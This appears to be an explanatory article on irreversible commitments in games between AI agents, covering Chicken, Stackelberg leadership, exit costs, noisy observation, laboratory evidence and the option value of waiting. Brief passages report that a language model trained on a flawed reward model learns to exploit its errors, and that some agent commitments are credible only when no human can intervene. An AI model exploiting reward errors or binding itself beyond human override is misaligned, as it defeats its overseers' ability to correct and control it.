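# Irreversible commitments in games between AI agents

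## What is a commitment, and when is it irreversible?

In game theory, a commitment is an act by which a player binds itself to a course of action, making it impossible to back out or attaching a penalty to doing so. Economists began studying commitment in the 1950s, with wage bargaining, tariff talks and military deterrence in mind. Computer scientists now study it for AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out actions with little human direction. A player that commits early and visibly can force others to adapt, and this often leaves it better off than keeping its options open. It also loses the chance to change course if the commitment proves a mistake. A commitment is irreversible when the penalty for backing out would exceed anything the player could gain by it.

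### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game is a situation in which two or more players choose among actions and the result for each depends on the choices of all. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player. In some games the players choose without seeing each other's choices. In others they move in turn, and the later player can react to the earlier one.

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, they get 30 each, and if both are aggressive, they get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. Aggression is the best response to a friendly player (50 rather than 30) and to an aggressive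 one (20 rather than 0). This makes it a dominant strategy for each player, meaning a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When both players follow it, they get 20 each, although they would get 30 each if both were friendly.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual aggression is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and in those games the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome.

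Chicken is such a game. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can insist on crossing first or yield. Give them these payoffs, with driver A's number first:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driver has a dominant strategy, because each does better by insisting if the other yields (4 rather than 2) and by yielding if the other insists (1 rather than −10). So there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver insists and the other yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields.

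If the drivers are in identical positions and neither can see the other's choice, there is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other driver insists. Insisting then earns an average of 4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p, and yielding earns 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p. A driver is willing to randomise only when these are equal, which happens at p = 2/13, or about 15%. The chance that both insist and collide is (2/13)², about 2.4%. Each driver's expected payoff is 2 − 2/13 = 24/13, or roughly 1.85. That is a little less than the 2 each would get if both always yielded, but mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because each driver would gain by insisting instead.

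Now suppose that only A can commit to insisting, and that B sees the commitment. B would get 1 by yielding and −10 by insisting, so B yields. A, the leader, gets 4, more than double its payoff in the random equilibrium. B, the follower, gets 1, which is less than before. Their combined payoff rises from about 3.7 to 5, and there is no longer a risk of a collision. If both drivers commit to insisting before either sees the other's commitment, they get −10 each.

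A shared understanding between players, like a commitment, can select one equilibrium from several. Myerson analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two players may each claim a valuable asset, and both lose if they clash. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, the risk of a clash reduces each player's expected payoff to zero. Myerson interprets the other two equilibria as a simple model of property. If both players share an understanding of who owns the asset, the owner claims it and the other defers, and neither has to commit. Commitment matters most where no such understanding exists, or where a player wants to overturn it.

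### Threats that nobody believes

Suppose A moves first, and B tries to avoid the disadvantage of moving second by announcing in advance that it will insist whatever A does. If A believed this, A would yield, and B would never have to carry out its threat. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, because A cannot gain by insisting against a driver who will certainly insist, and B gets its best payoff. But A has good reason to insist anyway, because B would then get 1 by yielding and −10 by carrying out its threat.

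Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that rules out plans like B's. It requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points the players expect never to reach. B's plan fails this standard because B would not want to carry out the threat when the time came. In this turn-by-turn Chicken, the only outcome that meets the standard is that A insists and B yields.

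The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem before game theorists had the formal tools for it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that someone who threatens to ram a car that will not give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, has no wish to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. He still has a reason to bind himself in advance, because if the other side believes the threat and gives way, he never has to carry it out. Myerson traces the later study of credible commitment in large part to Schelling, and quotes two of the field's founders, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, crediting Schelling with first pointing out its importance.

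Schelling's larger claim was that "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". His main example is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 from a seller who knows it is worth $20,000 to him. If the buyer just declares that $16,000 is his limit, the seller can wait for him to give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. $16,000 is therefore his real limit, and the seller can either accept it or lose the sale.

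Schelling suggested that union leaders may do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation. If the members come to believe that anything under $2 an hour would be a failure, the negotiators cannot settle at $1.60 even if they want to, and management can see this. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, then found many examples during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations.

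In all of these cases, the other side has to see and understand the commitment, or the player has given up flexibility for nothing. The commitment must also leave the other side something it can accept. A buyer who binds himself to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller needs at least $17,000 has ruled out a sale.

### Exit cost

The house buyer could still pay $17,000, but doing so would cost him an extra $5,000. It is therefore useful to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree and measure it by the exit cost, which is what an agent loses by abandoning its commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to breaking the commitment, and "hard" ones, which remove the alternative, as an invading army does when it burns its boats. A hard device is the limiting case, in which the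 agent cannot exit at any cost.

The bet holds the buyer to his limit only if the exit cost is large enough. With a forfeit of $1,000, he would break even at a price of $19,000, so a stubborn seller could hold out for nearly that much. A forfeit of $3,000 lowers the most he would pay to $17,000. With a forfeit of $4,000 or more, he would lose money at any price above $16,000, so raising the forfeit beyond $4,000 only adds a margin for error.

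Chicken has a threshold of the same kind. Suppose A commits to insisting but can still withdraw, at a penalty, after B has fixed its own choice. If B has insisted, A gets −10 by going through with it and 1 minus the exit penalty by withdrawing. Withdrawing is better whenever the penalty is below 11. B can work this out too, so it will insist, expecting A to back down. If the penalty is above 11, A will not withdraw, and B, knowing this, yields. An exit penalty of 12 therefore makes the commitment effectively irreversible in this game. If the collision payoff were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would be 101, and a penalty of 12 would not stop A from withdrawing. Whether a commitment is irreversible therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the commitment device.

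The stated exit cost can also differ from the real one. Schelling noted that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party might well accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The $5,000 would only be transferred from one person to another, and people can renegotiate a transfer. Bets with many people would bind the buyer more firmly, since the seller would have to find and pay every one of them.

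Both sides sometimes want to renegotiate a commitment. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out would hurt them both, so, as Schelling observed, they share an interest in undoing the commitment. They may still fail to do so, because different ways of undoing it favour different sides. The side making the threat could prepare a way out beforehand, but any loophole that the other side can see makes the threat less believable.

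Military systems provide stark examples of commitments that are hard to reverse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes Perimeter, the Soviet system often known as "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. There would be little chance to override it once something had triggered it, which made it both valuable as a deterrent and dangerous. The paper also describes a 2003 incident in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. The exit cost was zero on paper, but a low exit cost doesn't ensure that anyone will see the need to leave in time.

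### What a commitment can depend on

A's commitment in Chicken is unconditional, meaning A will insist whatever B does. An unconditional commitment doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Myerson's payoffs, a player who commits to being friendly invites the other to take 50 and leave him with 0, and if he commits to aggression, the players reach the same bad outcome they would have reached without the commitment.

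A conditional commitment, which depends on what others do or commit to, can solve the problem. Suppose one player credibly commits to being friendly if and only if the other is. The other player then gets 30 for being friendly and 20 for being aggressive, so it chooses to be friendly. Dafoe and colleagues make this point with the Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that conditional commitments are usually much harder for one agent to construct alone, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

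Deterrence also requires a conditional commitment. A country that wants to stop a neighbour from moving its troops has to commit to fighting if the neighbour moves them and to keeping the peace otherwise. It gains little by committing to fight in all circumstances, since the neighbour would then have no reason to hold back. Schelling pointed out that in some games a player needs both a threat and a promise, and has to commit in each case to the opposite of what he would otherwise prefer.

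Commitments also differ in how many parties it takes to make them. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, for example by sinking money into a project or destroying one of its own options. A multilateral commitment takes effect only when several parties consent, as with a legal contract. Several unilateral commitments can add up to a joint one if each is conditional on the others. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge.

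It also matters who can release the agent from its commitment. The house buyer's bet works only if the seller cannot cancel it. A promise to a trading partner is different, because the partner benefits from it and may release the promiser. Schelling remarked that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. This right makes it possible for others to lend to them or sign contracts with them, even though it sounds like a burden.

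### When the strategy itself is a gamble

So far we have assumed that the players know what each outcome is worth. A high-variance strategy is one whose payoff could be very high or very low. For example, a firm follows one when it claims a new market before anyone knows the market's size.

Suppose that in Chicken the prize for insisting when the other driver yields is either 14 or −6, with equal chances, so the average is still 4. A commits to insisting, B yields, and A then learns which prize it has won. If the prize is −6, A would prefer the outcome in which both yield, which gives it 2. Being free to switch to that outcome would raise A's expected payoff from 4 to 8. This gain of 4 is the option value, meaning what an agent gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. If the prize were either 5 or 3, the average would be the same, but A would never want to switch, so the option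 value would be zero.

B yields only if A's exit cost is above 11, but escaping the bad prize is worth only 8 to A. An exit cost high enough to convince B would therefore trap A with a payoff of −6 if the prize is bad. With an exit cost below 8, A could escape the bad prize, but B would foresee that A would also back down under pressure, and would insist. As long as the exit cost is the same whatever A's reason for leaving, A cannot both convince B and be able to escape a bad prize. A could avoid the trap by waiting to learn the prize before committing, but B might commit first.

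These questions are sharper for AI agents because developers can fix an agent's behaviour in code. Hammond and colleagues note that other agents could in theory read this code to predict what the agent will do, and that anyone able to run it can test it on many different inputs before dealing with the agent. Human negotiators can't be inspected or tested in this way. Software is also easy to copy, so a very large number of agents may follow the same rule, and a mistaken commitment would then be repeated in all of them. Hammond and colleagues also warn that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept. They report that mutual inspection of code had not yet found practical applications.

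## When does committing first pay?

In Chicken, the driver who commits to insisting gets 4 instead of about 1.85. Leaders gain less in other games, and in some the follower does better than the leader. Game theorists usually tell these cases apart with the leader-follower model, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced in 1934 to study competition between two firms. They call its solution a Stackelberg equilibrium.

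### The leader-follower model

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each chooses how many units to produce. The price is 12 minus the total number of units. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 units in equilibrium, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose firm A chooses first and firm B sees the choice. Solving such a game starts with the last move. If A produces q units, B's best response is to produce (12 − q)/2. A can work this out in advance, so it knows the price will also be (12 − q)/2 and its own profit will be q(12 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 6. So A produces 6 units, B cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. A earns 18 and B earns 9.

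The value of commitment is the difference between what a player gets as leader and what it would get if both players chose at the same time. Here it is 2. A gets this benefit only if B sees A's quantity before choosing its own, believes A is committed to it, and responds in its own best interest. A must also know B's payoffs well enough to predict that response. The model assumes that A knows its own payoffs too, so it leaves out high-variance strategies.

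A's choice must also be final. Once B has settled on 3 units, A would earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 units, instead of 18 by producing 6. If B thought A could still make this change, B would produce more than 3, and the only stable outcome would again be 4 units each.

### Committing to a dominated action

In the next game the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. The leader's payoff comes first.

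| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is a dominant strategy for the leader, since it gives 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader visibly commits to Bottom, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 3, even though Bottom is worse for the leader than Top whatever the follower does.

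Dominance compares the leader's actions while holding the follower's action fixed, but a visible commitment changes the follower's action. So the leader is choosing between Top with Left, which gives it 2, and Bottom with Right, which gives it 3. A player that can commit therefore shouldn't discard an action just because another one dominates it.

As in Chicken, the commitment is credible only if the exit cost is high enough. Here it must be more than 1, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader could get 4 instead of 3 by switching from Bottom to Top. If the exit cost is smaller, the follower expects the switch and plays Left. The leader then switches and gets 2 minus the exit cost, which is less than it would have got without committing.

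A dominant strategy on the follower's side is a bigger obstacle, because the follower will then do the same thing whatever the leader commits to. A game from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, shows how much can depend on which player leads:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
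| **Bottom** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

Bottom is dominant for the row player, so both players get 20 if they move simultaneously. If the row player leads, it commits to Top, the column player responds with Left, and both get 40. If the column player leads, the row player still chooses Bottom, and both get 20 again. Liu and colleagues use the example to argue that designers of multi-agent systems should choose the order in which agents decide rather than accept the order the environment supplies.

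### Committing to a mixture

A leader can sometimes do better by committing to a mixed strategy, which picks among several actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the first of the two tables above, suppose the leader commits to playing Top with probability p. The follower's expected payoff is then p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it chooses Right if p is below one half. When the follower chooses Right, the leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which rises with p. The leader therefore does best at p = 1/2, where it gets 3.5 on average, provided that the follower, who is now indifferent, still chooses Right.

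Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, mistakenly concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain in the same game. Committing to Bottom alone raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which is two thirds of the total gain of 1.5.

The mixture works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the follower saw the result, it would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader would average only 2.5. Security patrols are the best-known application. An attacker who watches an airport for weeks may learn how often guards visit each terminal without learning where they will be tomorrow. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems built on this model that have helped schedule security at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on flights and US Coast Guard patrols.

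The leader's gain in this example reflects a general result. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in finite two-player games, a leader that can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as it would in any Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play. The leader can commit to the strategy it would have used in the Nash equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to that, so the leader can get the same payoff, and it may do better by committing to a different strategy.

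Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Each action recommended to the follower goes with a particular probability mixture of actions recommended to the leader. The leader can commit to the mixture from the pairing that gives it the highest average payoff, and the follower will still want to take the corresponding action.

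Both arguments rely on an indifferent follower doing what the leader prefers. In almost all games this assumption isn't needed, because the leader can shift its probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that reply. In the remaining games, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in an interval, depending on how the follower breaks ties. The guarantee is then that this interval as a whole is never worse for the leader than the range of its Nash payoffs. Von Stengel concludes in a lecture summary that being able to commit never hurts the leader.

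That holds only when the leader can commit to any mixture. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines leaders that can commit only to certain sets of actions, such as producing between 5 and 7 units. If these sets are non-overlapping ranges that together cover every possible action, the leader's payoff lies between what it gets from simultaneous play and what it gets from full commitment. With other sets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

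### How fragile the best commitment is

In Chicken, the leader's best commitment is to a single action, while in the game with Top and Bottom it is a mixture. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps explain the difference by showing that, in almost all two-player games, the leader's best commitment can be a single action only if that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Otherwise, the leader would prefer some other action against the same reply, and it could improve on its commitment by mixing in a little of that action without changing what the follower does.

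So when the leader's best commitment is to a single action, it only selects among outcomes that were already equilibria, as in Chicken. If the leader's best payoff is higher than any equilibrium would give it, like the 3.5 above, it has to commit to a mixed strategy to get that payoff.

The weakness of such a mixture is that the follower can have another best response that would leave the leader worse off. Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable when the follower has such a response. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is a mixture.

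The proof divides the leader's possible mixtures into regions according to which reply the follower prefers. Within each region, the leader's payoff is linear in the mixture's probabilities, so it is highest at a corner of the region. Any corner that isn't a single action lies on a border between regions, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. Only a coincidence in the payoffs would make the leader indifferent between them as well.

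In the game with Top and Bottom, the leader gets 3.5 from an even mix if the follower picks Right and 1.5 if it picks Left. The follower gets 0.5 either way, so the leader's result depends on a choice that makes no difference to the follower. Bulinski and colleagues also show that such gaps are rarely small when payoffs vary widely. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the probability that its best commitment is a mixture with a gap of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W.

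A leader can guard against a wrong reply by staying away from the point where the follower is indifferent. If the leader plays Top with probability p below one half, the follower loses 1 − 2p by choosing Left instead of Right, and the leader earns 3 + p if the follower chooses Right. At p = 0.4, the follower loses 0.2 by choosing Left, and the leader still earns 3.4 if the follower chooses Right. Committing to Bottom alone lowers the leader's payoff from Right to 3, but the follower then loses 1 by choosing Left.

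This margin also protects against mistakes about the follower's payoffs. Suppose the leader relies on the table, but the follower actually gets 2 from Top and Left, not 1. The follower then prefers Left whenever p is above one third. A leader committed to p = 0.49 gets 1.49, less than the 2 it would have got without committing, while a leader committed to Bottom still gets 3. When an agent can't withdraw a commitment and is unsure how others will respond, the commitment with the highest calculated payoff may therefore be a poor choice.

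Garrido-Merchán describes a related problem in training language models from human feedback. The designer, as leader, fixes a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. Training then finds the behaviour that scores highest. If the reward model contains errors, the best response includes exploiting them.

### When leading does not help

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A leader that commits to heads loses every time, because the follower shows tails. Its best commitment is an even mix of heads and tails, which gives it an average of 0, the same as in simultaneous play. In every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a leader that can commit to a mix does no better or worse by committing first than it would in simultaneous play. A leader that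 can't mix may do worse.

Mixing doesn't rescue an unconditional commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because aggression is the follower's best response to any mixture.

In other games, the leader does better than if both players moved at the same time, but the follower does better still. Suppose two firms share eight customers and compete on price. Each firm gets four customers if their prices are equal, and takes one from its rival for each unit its price is lower. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 16. If firm A commits first to a price of p, firm B's best response is (4 + p)/2. A's best price is then 6, and B responds with 5. A keeps three customers and earns 18, while B gets five customers and earns 25.

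| | Both choose at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing on quantity** | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| **Competing on price** | 16 | 18 | 25 |

Commitment is worth 2 to the leader in both markets, but it affects the follower very differently. A firm that commits to a large quantity forces its rival to cut back. A firm that commits to a high price makes it profitable for its rival to raise its price too, while still undercutting the leader. Esther Gal-Or analysed this second-mover advantage in a 1985 paper. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem does not contradict it, because the theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, not with following.

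The distinction matters when nobody has fixed the order of moves. Each firm wants to lead when they compete on quantities and to follow when they compete on prices, although with prices both would rather have some leader than none. Von Stengel observed that duopolists either both want to move first or both want to move second, which makes it hard to explain how an order of moves would arise on its own.

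### When the follower sees imperfectly

The leader-follower model assumes that the follower sees the commitment without error. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage.

The argument is easiest to follow in a game that two economists later used to test it. The leader is a firm that can expand its output or hold it steady, and the follower can give way or hold:

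| | Follower gives way | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Holding dominates expanding for the leader, so both firms hold when they move simultaneously, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader visibly commits to expanding, the follower gives way and the leader gets 4.80, so commitment is worth 1.60 to the leader.

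Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's action, and that the report is wrong 1% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always expands. If there were, the follower would treat any report of holding as an error and give way regardless, so the leader would do better by holding, which would give it 6.40. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader holds, and the follower ignores the report and holds too. The leader then gets 3.20, the same as if the follower couldn't see its action at all.

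van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. They also proposed a theory of how players select among equilibria, and it picks this one.

In the mixed equilibrium of the game above, the leader expands 99% of the time and holds 1%. A report of holding is now as likely to be true as false, so the follower can no longer dismiss it. After such a report, the follower is indifferent and gives way about 49% of the time, just enough to make the leader indifferent between holding and expanding. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, so it keeps 99% of the value of commitment. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, the leader expands 90% of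 the time, earns 4.60, and still keeps seven eighths of the value.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used software to compute every equilibrium of Bagwell's example. When reports are 99% accurate, there are three: the leader never commits in the first, rarely commits in the second, and almost always commits in the third. The third exists as long as reports are at least 75% accurate. In theory, then, the leader can keep its advantage despite noise, but noise adds equilibria without that advantage, and the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

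Making the leader's action costly to observe may reduce the value of commitment more than making observation noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) studies followers who can see the leader's action perfectly but must pay a small amount to do so. A follower who is already sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay, but if nobody checks, the leader has no reason to do what the follower expects. The paper finds that in many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't see the action at all. However, this result depends on how observation works. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) analyses a contest in which the follower can pay for a more or less precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

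### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with the game of expanding and holding. They recruited 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin and split them into three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. Reports were always correct in the first group, wrong 1% of the time in the second, and wrong 10% of the time in the third. The students played five rounds for money, kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice. The instructions labelled the actions only as left and right.

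The experimenters had students draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips to make the noise believable. The leader wrote a decision on a sticker inside an envelope, and the chip determined whether the report on the outside was right or wrong. The follower chose based on the report and could open the envelope only afterwards.

The number of leaders who expanded, out of 20, was as follows:

| Round | Perfect reports | 1% wrong | 10% wrong |
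|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The last two columns both rose, whereas Bagwell's prediction implies that they should have fallen towards zero. With 10% noise, only seven leaders expanded in the first round, which roughly matched his prediction, but that number had doubled by the fifth round. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players moved towards the outcome that van Damme and Hurkens had emphasised. The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, which covers four versions of the game, also reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

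The followers' choices suggest a simpler explanation than either theory, which is that they mostly took the report at face value. With 10% noise, followers received 52 reports of expansion over the five rounds and gave way after 49 of them. They received 48 reports of holding and held after 41. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the report. In the mixed equilibrium, they give way after 37.5% of the reports of holding, but these followers did so after only about 15%. Against followers who behaved like this, expanding earned a leader about 4.36 on average and holding earned about 3.92. Leaders therefore had good reason to expand, and more of them did so over the five rounds.

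The evidence comes from only a few dozen students playing a handful of rounds. The group with perfect reports is also hard to use as a benchmark, because by the end its leaders expanded less often than leaders in the group with 1% noise. Huck and Müller attributed this to boredom because they saw students change their choices for no obvious reason, though they acknowledged that some leaders may have wanted to be fair. A few followers also gave up money to punish a leader who had expanded. One follower with perfect reports did so in every round after the first, even though giving way would have paid him three times as much.

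## When is it better to wait than to commit to a risky strategy?

An agent that commits to a high-variance strategy doesn't yet know how well the strategy will turn out, and might find out by waiting. Economists first studied this choice for a decision-maker with no rivals, and later asked what changes when a rival may act first.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) show that even risk-neutral people take irreversible steps too readily if they treat uncertain future benefits as certain to equal their average.

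Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the argument using the example of a tract of wild land. A planner can develop the land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide again later. At first the planner knows only the first-period benefits of each choice, but will learn the second-period benefits before deciding again.

Suppose that in the second period development will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and preservation will be worth 4. A planner who expects to learn nothing compares the averages, 5 and 4, and plans to develop. A planner who will learn development's value before choosing can develop if it is 10 and preserve if it is 0, which gives an average of 7. The option value is the difference between 7 and 5, or 2. Developing now is therefore right only if it brings at least 2 more than preservation in the first period.

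The option value can't be negative, because choosing the better of two results each time gives an average at least as high as always choosing the one with the higher average.

Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly hypothetical case in which preserving a mountainous area of Mexico might lead to a new perennial corn. They assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from development and only $0.76 billion from preservation. The option value was still $328 million, so they concluded that development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

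*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates two reasons why waiting can be valuable. The agent can still carry out the project later, and it may know more by then. Someone who compares a project only with never doing it misses both. In the wild land example, development beats permanent preservation by 1 on average. But the option to develop later is worth 1 even without new information, and learning adds 2, so waiting is better if the first-period benefits are equal.

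Henry predicted that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for this prediction in a laboratory experiment, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

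It must also be possible to get the information without making the commitment. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the case where only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces new information. In that case, the reason to wait can disappear.

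### What a rival changes

Suppose an agent has a plan that gains H with probability q and loses L otherwise. If the agent commits now, it can't back out, and its average payoff is qH − (1 − q)L. If it waits, it learns whether the plan is good and can decline a bad one, getting zero. With no rival, the average payoff from waiting is qH. As long as committing now is better than doing nothing, the option value of waiting is (1 − q)L, the average loss it avoids.

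Now suppose that a rival pre-empts the agent with probability r while it waits, whether or not the plan is good, and leaves it with s. Waiting is then worth (1 − r)qH + rs. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about its average payoff, commits early only if

qH − (1 − q)L > (1 − r)qH + rs,

which simplifies to

**r(qH − s) > (1 − q)L.**

The left side is the average cost of being pre-empted, and the right side is the average loss from committing to a bad plan.

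If q = 0.7, H = 10, s = 1 and L = 10, the condition is 6r > 3, so the agent commits early if the chance of pre-emption is above 50%. If L is 20 instead, the condition becomes 6r > 6, which no probability can satisfy. Even an agent that is certain to be pre-empted has no reason to commit, because it would get 1 on average either way.

An agent can lose value by either overestimating or underestimating r, the chance of pre-emption. With L back at 10, committing early is worth 4. If r is actually 30%, waiting is worth 5.2, so an agent that commits because it overestimates r gives up 1.2. If r is actually 80%, waiting is worth only 2.2, so an agent that waits because it underestimates r gives up 1.8.

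To see the effect of variance alone, we can widen the gap between H and L while keeping the average payoff from committing at 4:

| Gain if the plan is good | Loss if it is bad | Average payoff from committing | Commit early if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 50% |
| 19 | 31 | 4 | 76% |
| 40 | 80 | 4 | 89% |

The agent must think pre-emption is more likely before it commits to a riskier plan. If m is the average payoff from committing, committing is better when r(m − s) > (1 − r)(1 − q)L. A wider spread of payoffs raises L and leaves m unchanged, so it favours waiting. The exception is r = 1, when the agent is certain to be pre-empted and will never get to use what it learns. The right side is then zero, so the agent only compares m with s, and the spread makes no difference.

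Waiting is also less attractive when the agent learns less from it. Suppose the agent learns the plan's quality only half the time, and otherwise goes ahead without knowing it if nobody has pre-empted the plan. In the original example, the chance of pre-emption above which the agent should commit early then falls from 50% to 33%. If the agent learns nothing by waiting, any chance of pre-emption is enough to make it commit early.

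The agent's inequality leaves out harm to other people. Suppose r is 0.8, so the left side is 4.8, the right side is 3, and the agent commits. If a bad plan would also cause bystanders a loss of 10, the expected loss to the agent and bystanders together is 0.3 × 20, or 6, which is more than the 4.8 the agent gains by not being pre-empted. The agent would wait if it counted the bystanders' losses, but its own payoffs give it no reason to count them. Waiting also wouldn't protect the bystanders if the rival would go ahead blind with the same plan.

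### How pre-emption uses up the gain

The inequality treats r as fixed, but a rival's decision to move early depends on what it expects the agent to do. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied this for firms that choose when to adopt a new technology and can react to each other. They showed that with two firms, the threat of pre-emption makes their gains equal.

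Suppose two firms are deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year. The first to adopt earns 3 for each year it has waited, up to a maximum of 30 in year 10, and the other earns 12. A firm without a rival would adopt in year 10. But if one firm plans to wait until then, the other can adopt slightly earlier and earn almost 30 instead of 12. The firm that planned to wait then has a reason to adopt even earlier. This continues back to year 4, when both firms earn 12, and the gains from waiting until year 10 are lost.

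But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if pre-empting brings only a small gain, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. With more than two firms, the threat of pre-emption doesn't generally make their gains equal.

Uncertainty can also keep players from rushing to commit. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* analyses two firms that can add capacity several times in a market whose demand grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, the option to wait is so valuable that in the only equilibrium both firms invest together at the socially optimal date.

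### Commitment against flexibility

An agent may also gain from waiting because it can adjust its action to what it learns, as well as decline a bad plan. Barbara Spencer and James Brander studied the trade-off between commitment and this flexibility in 1992, for firms that choose their output under uncertain demand.

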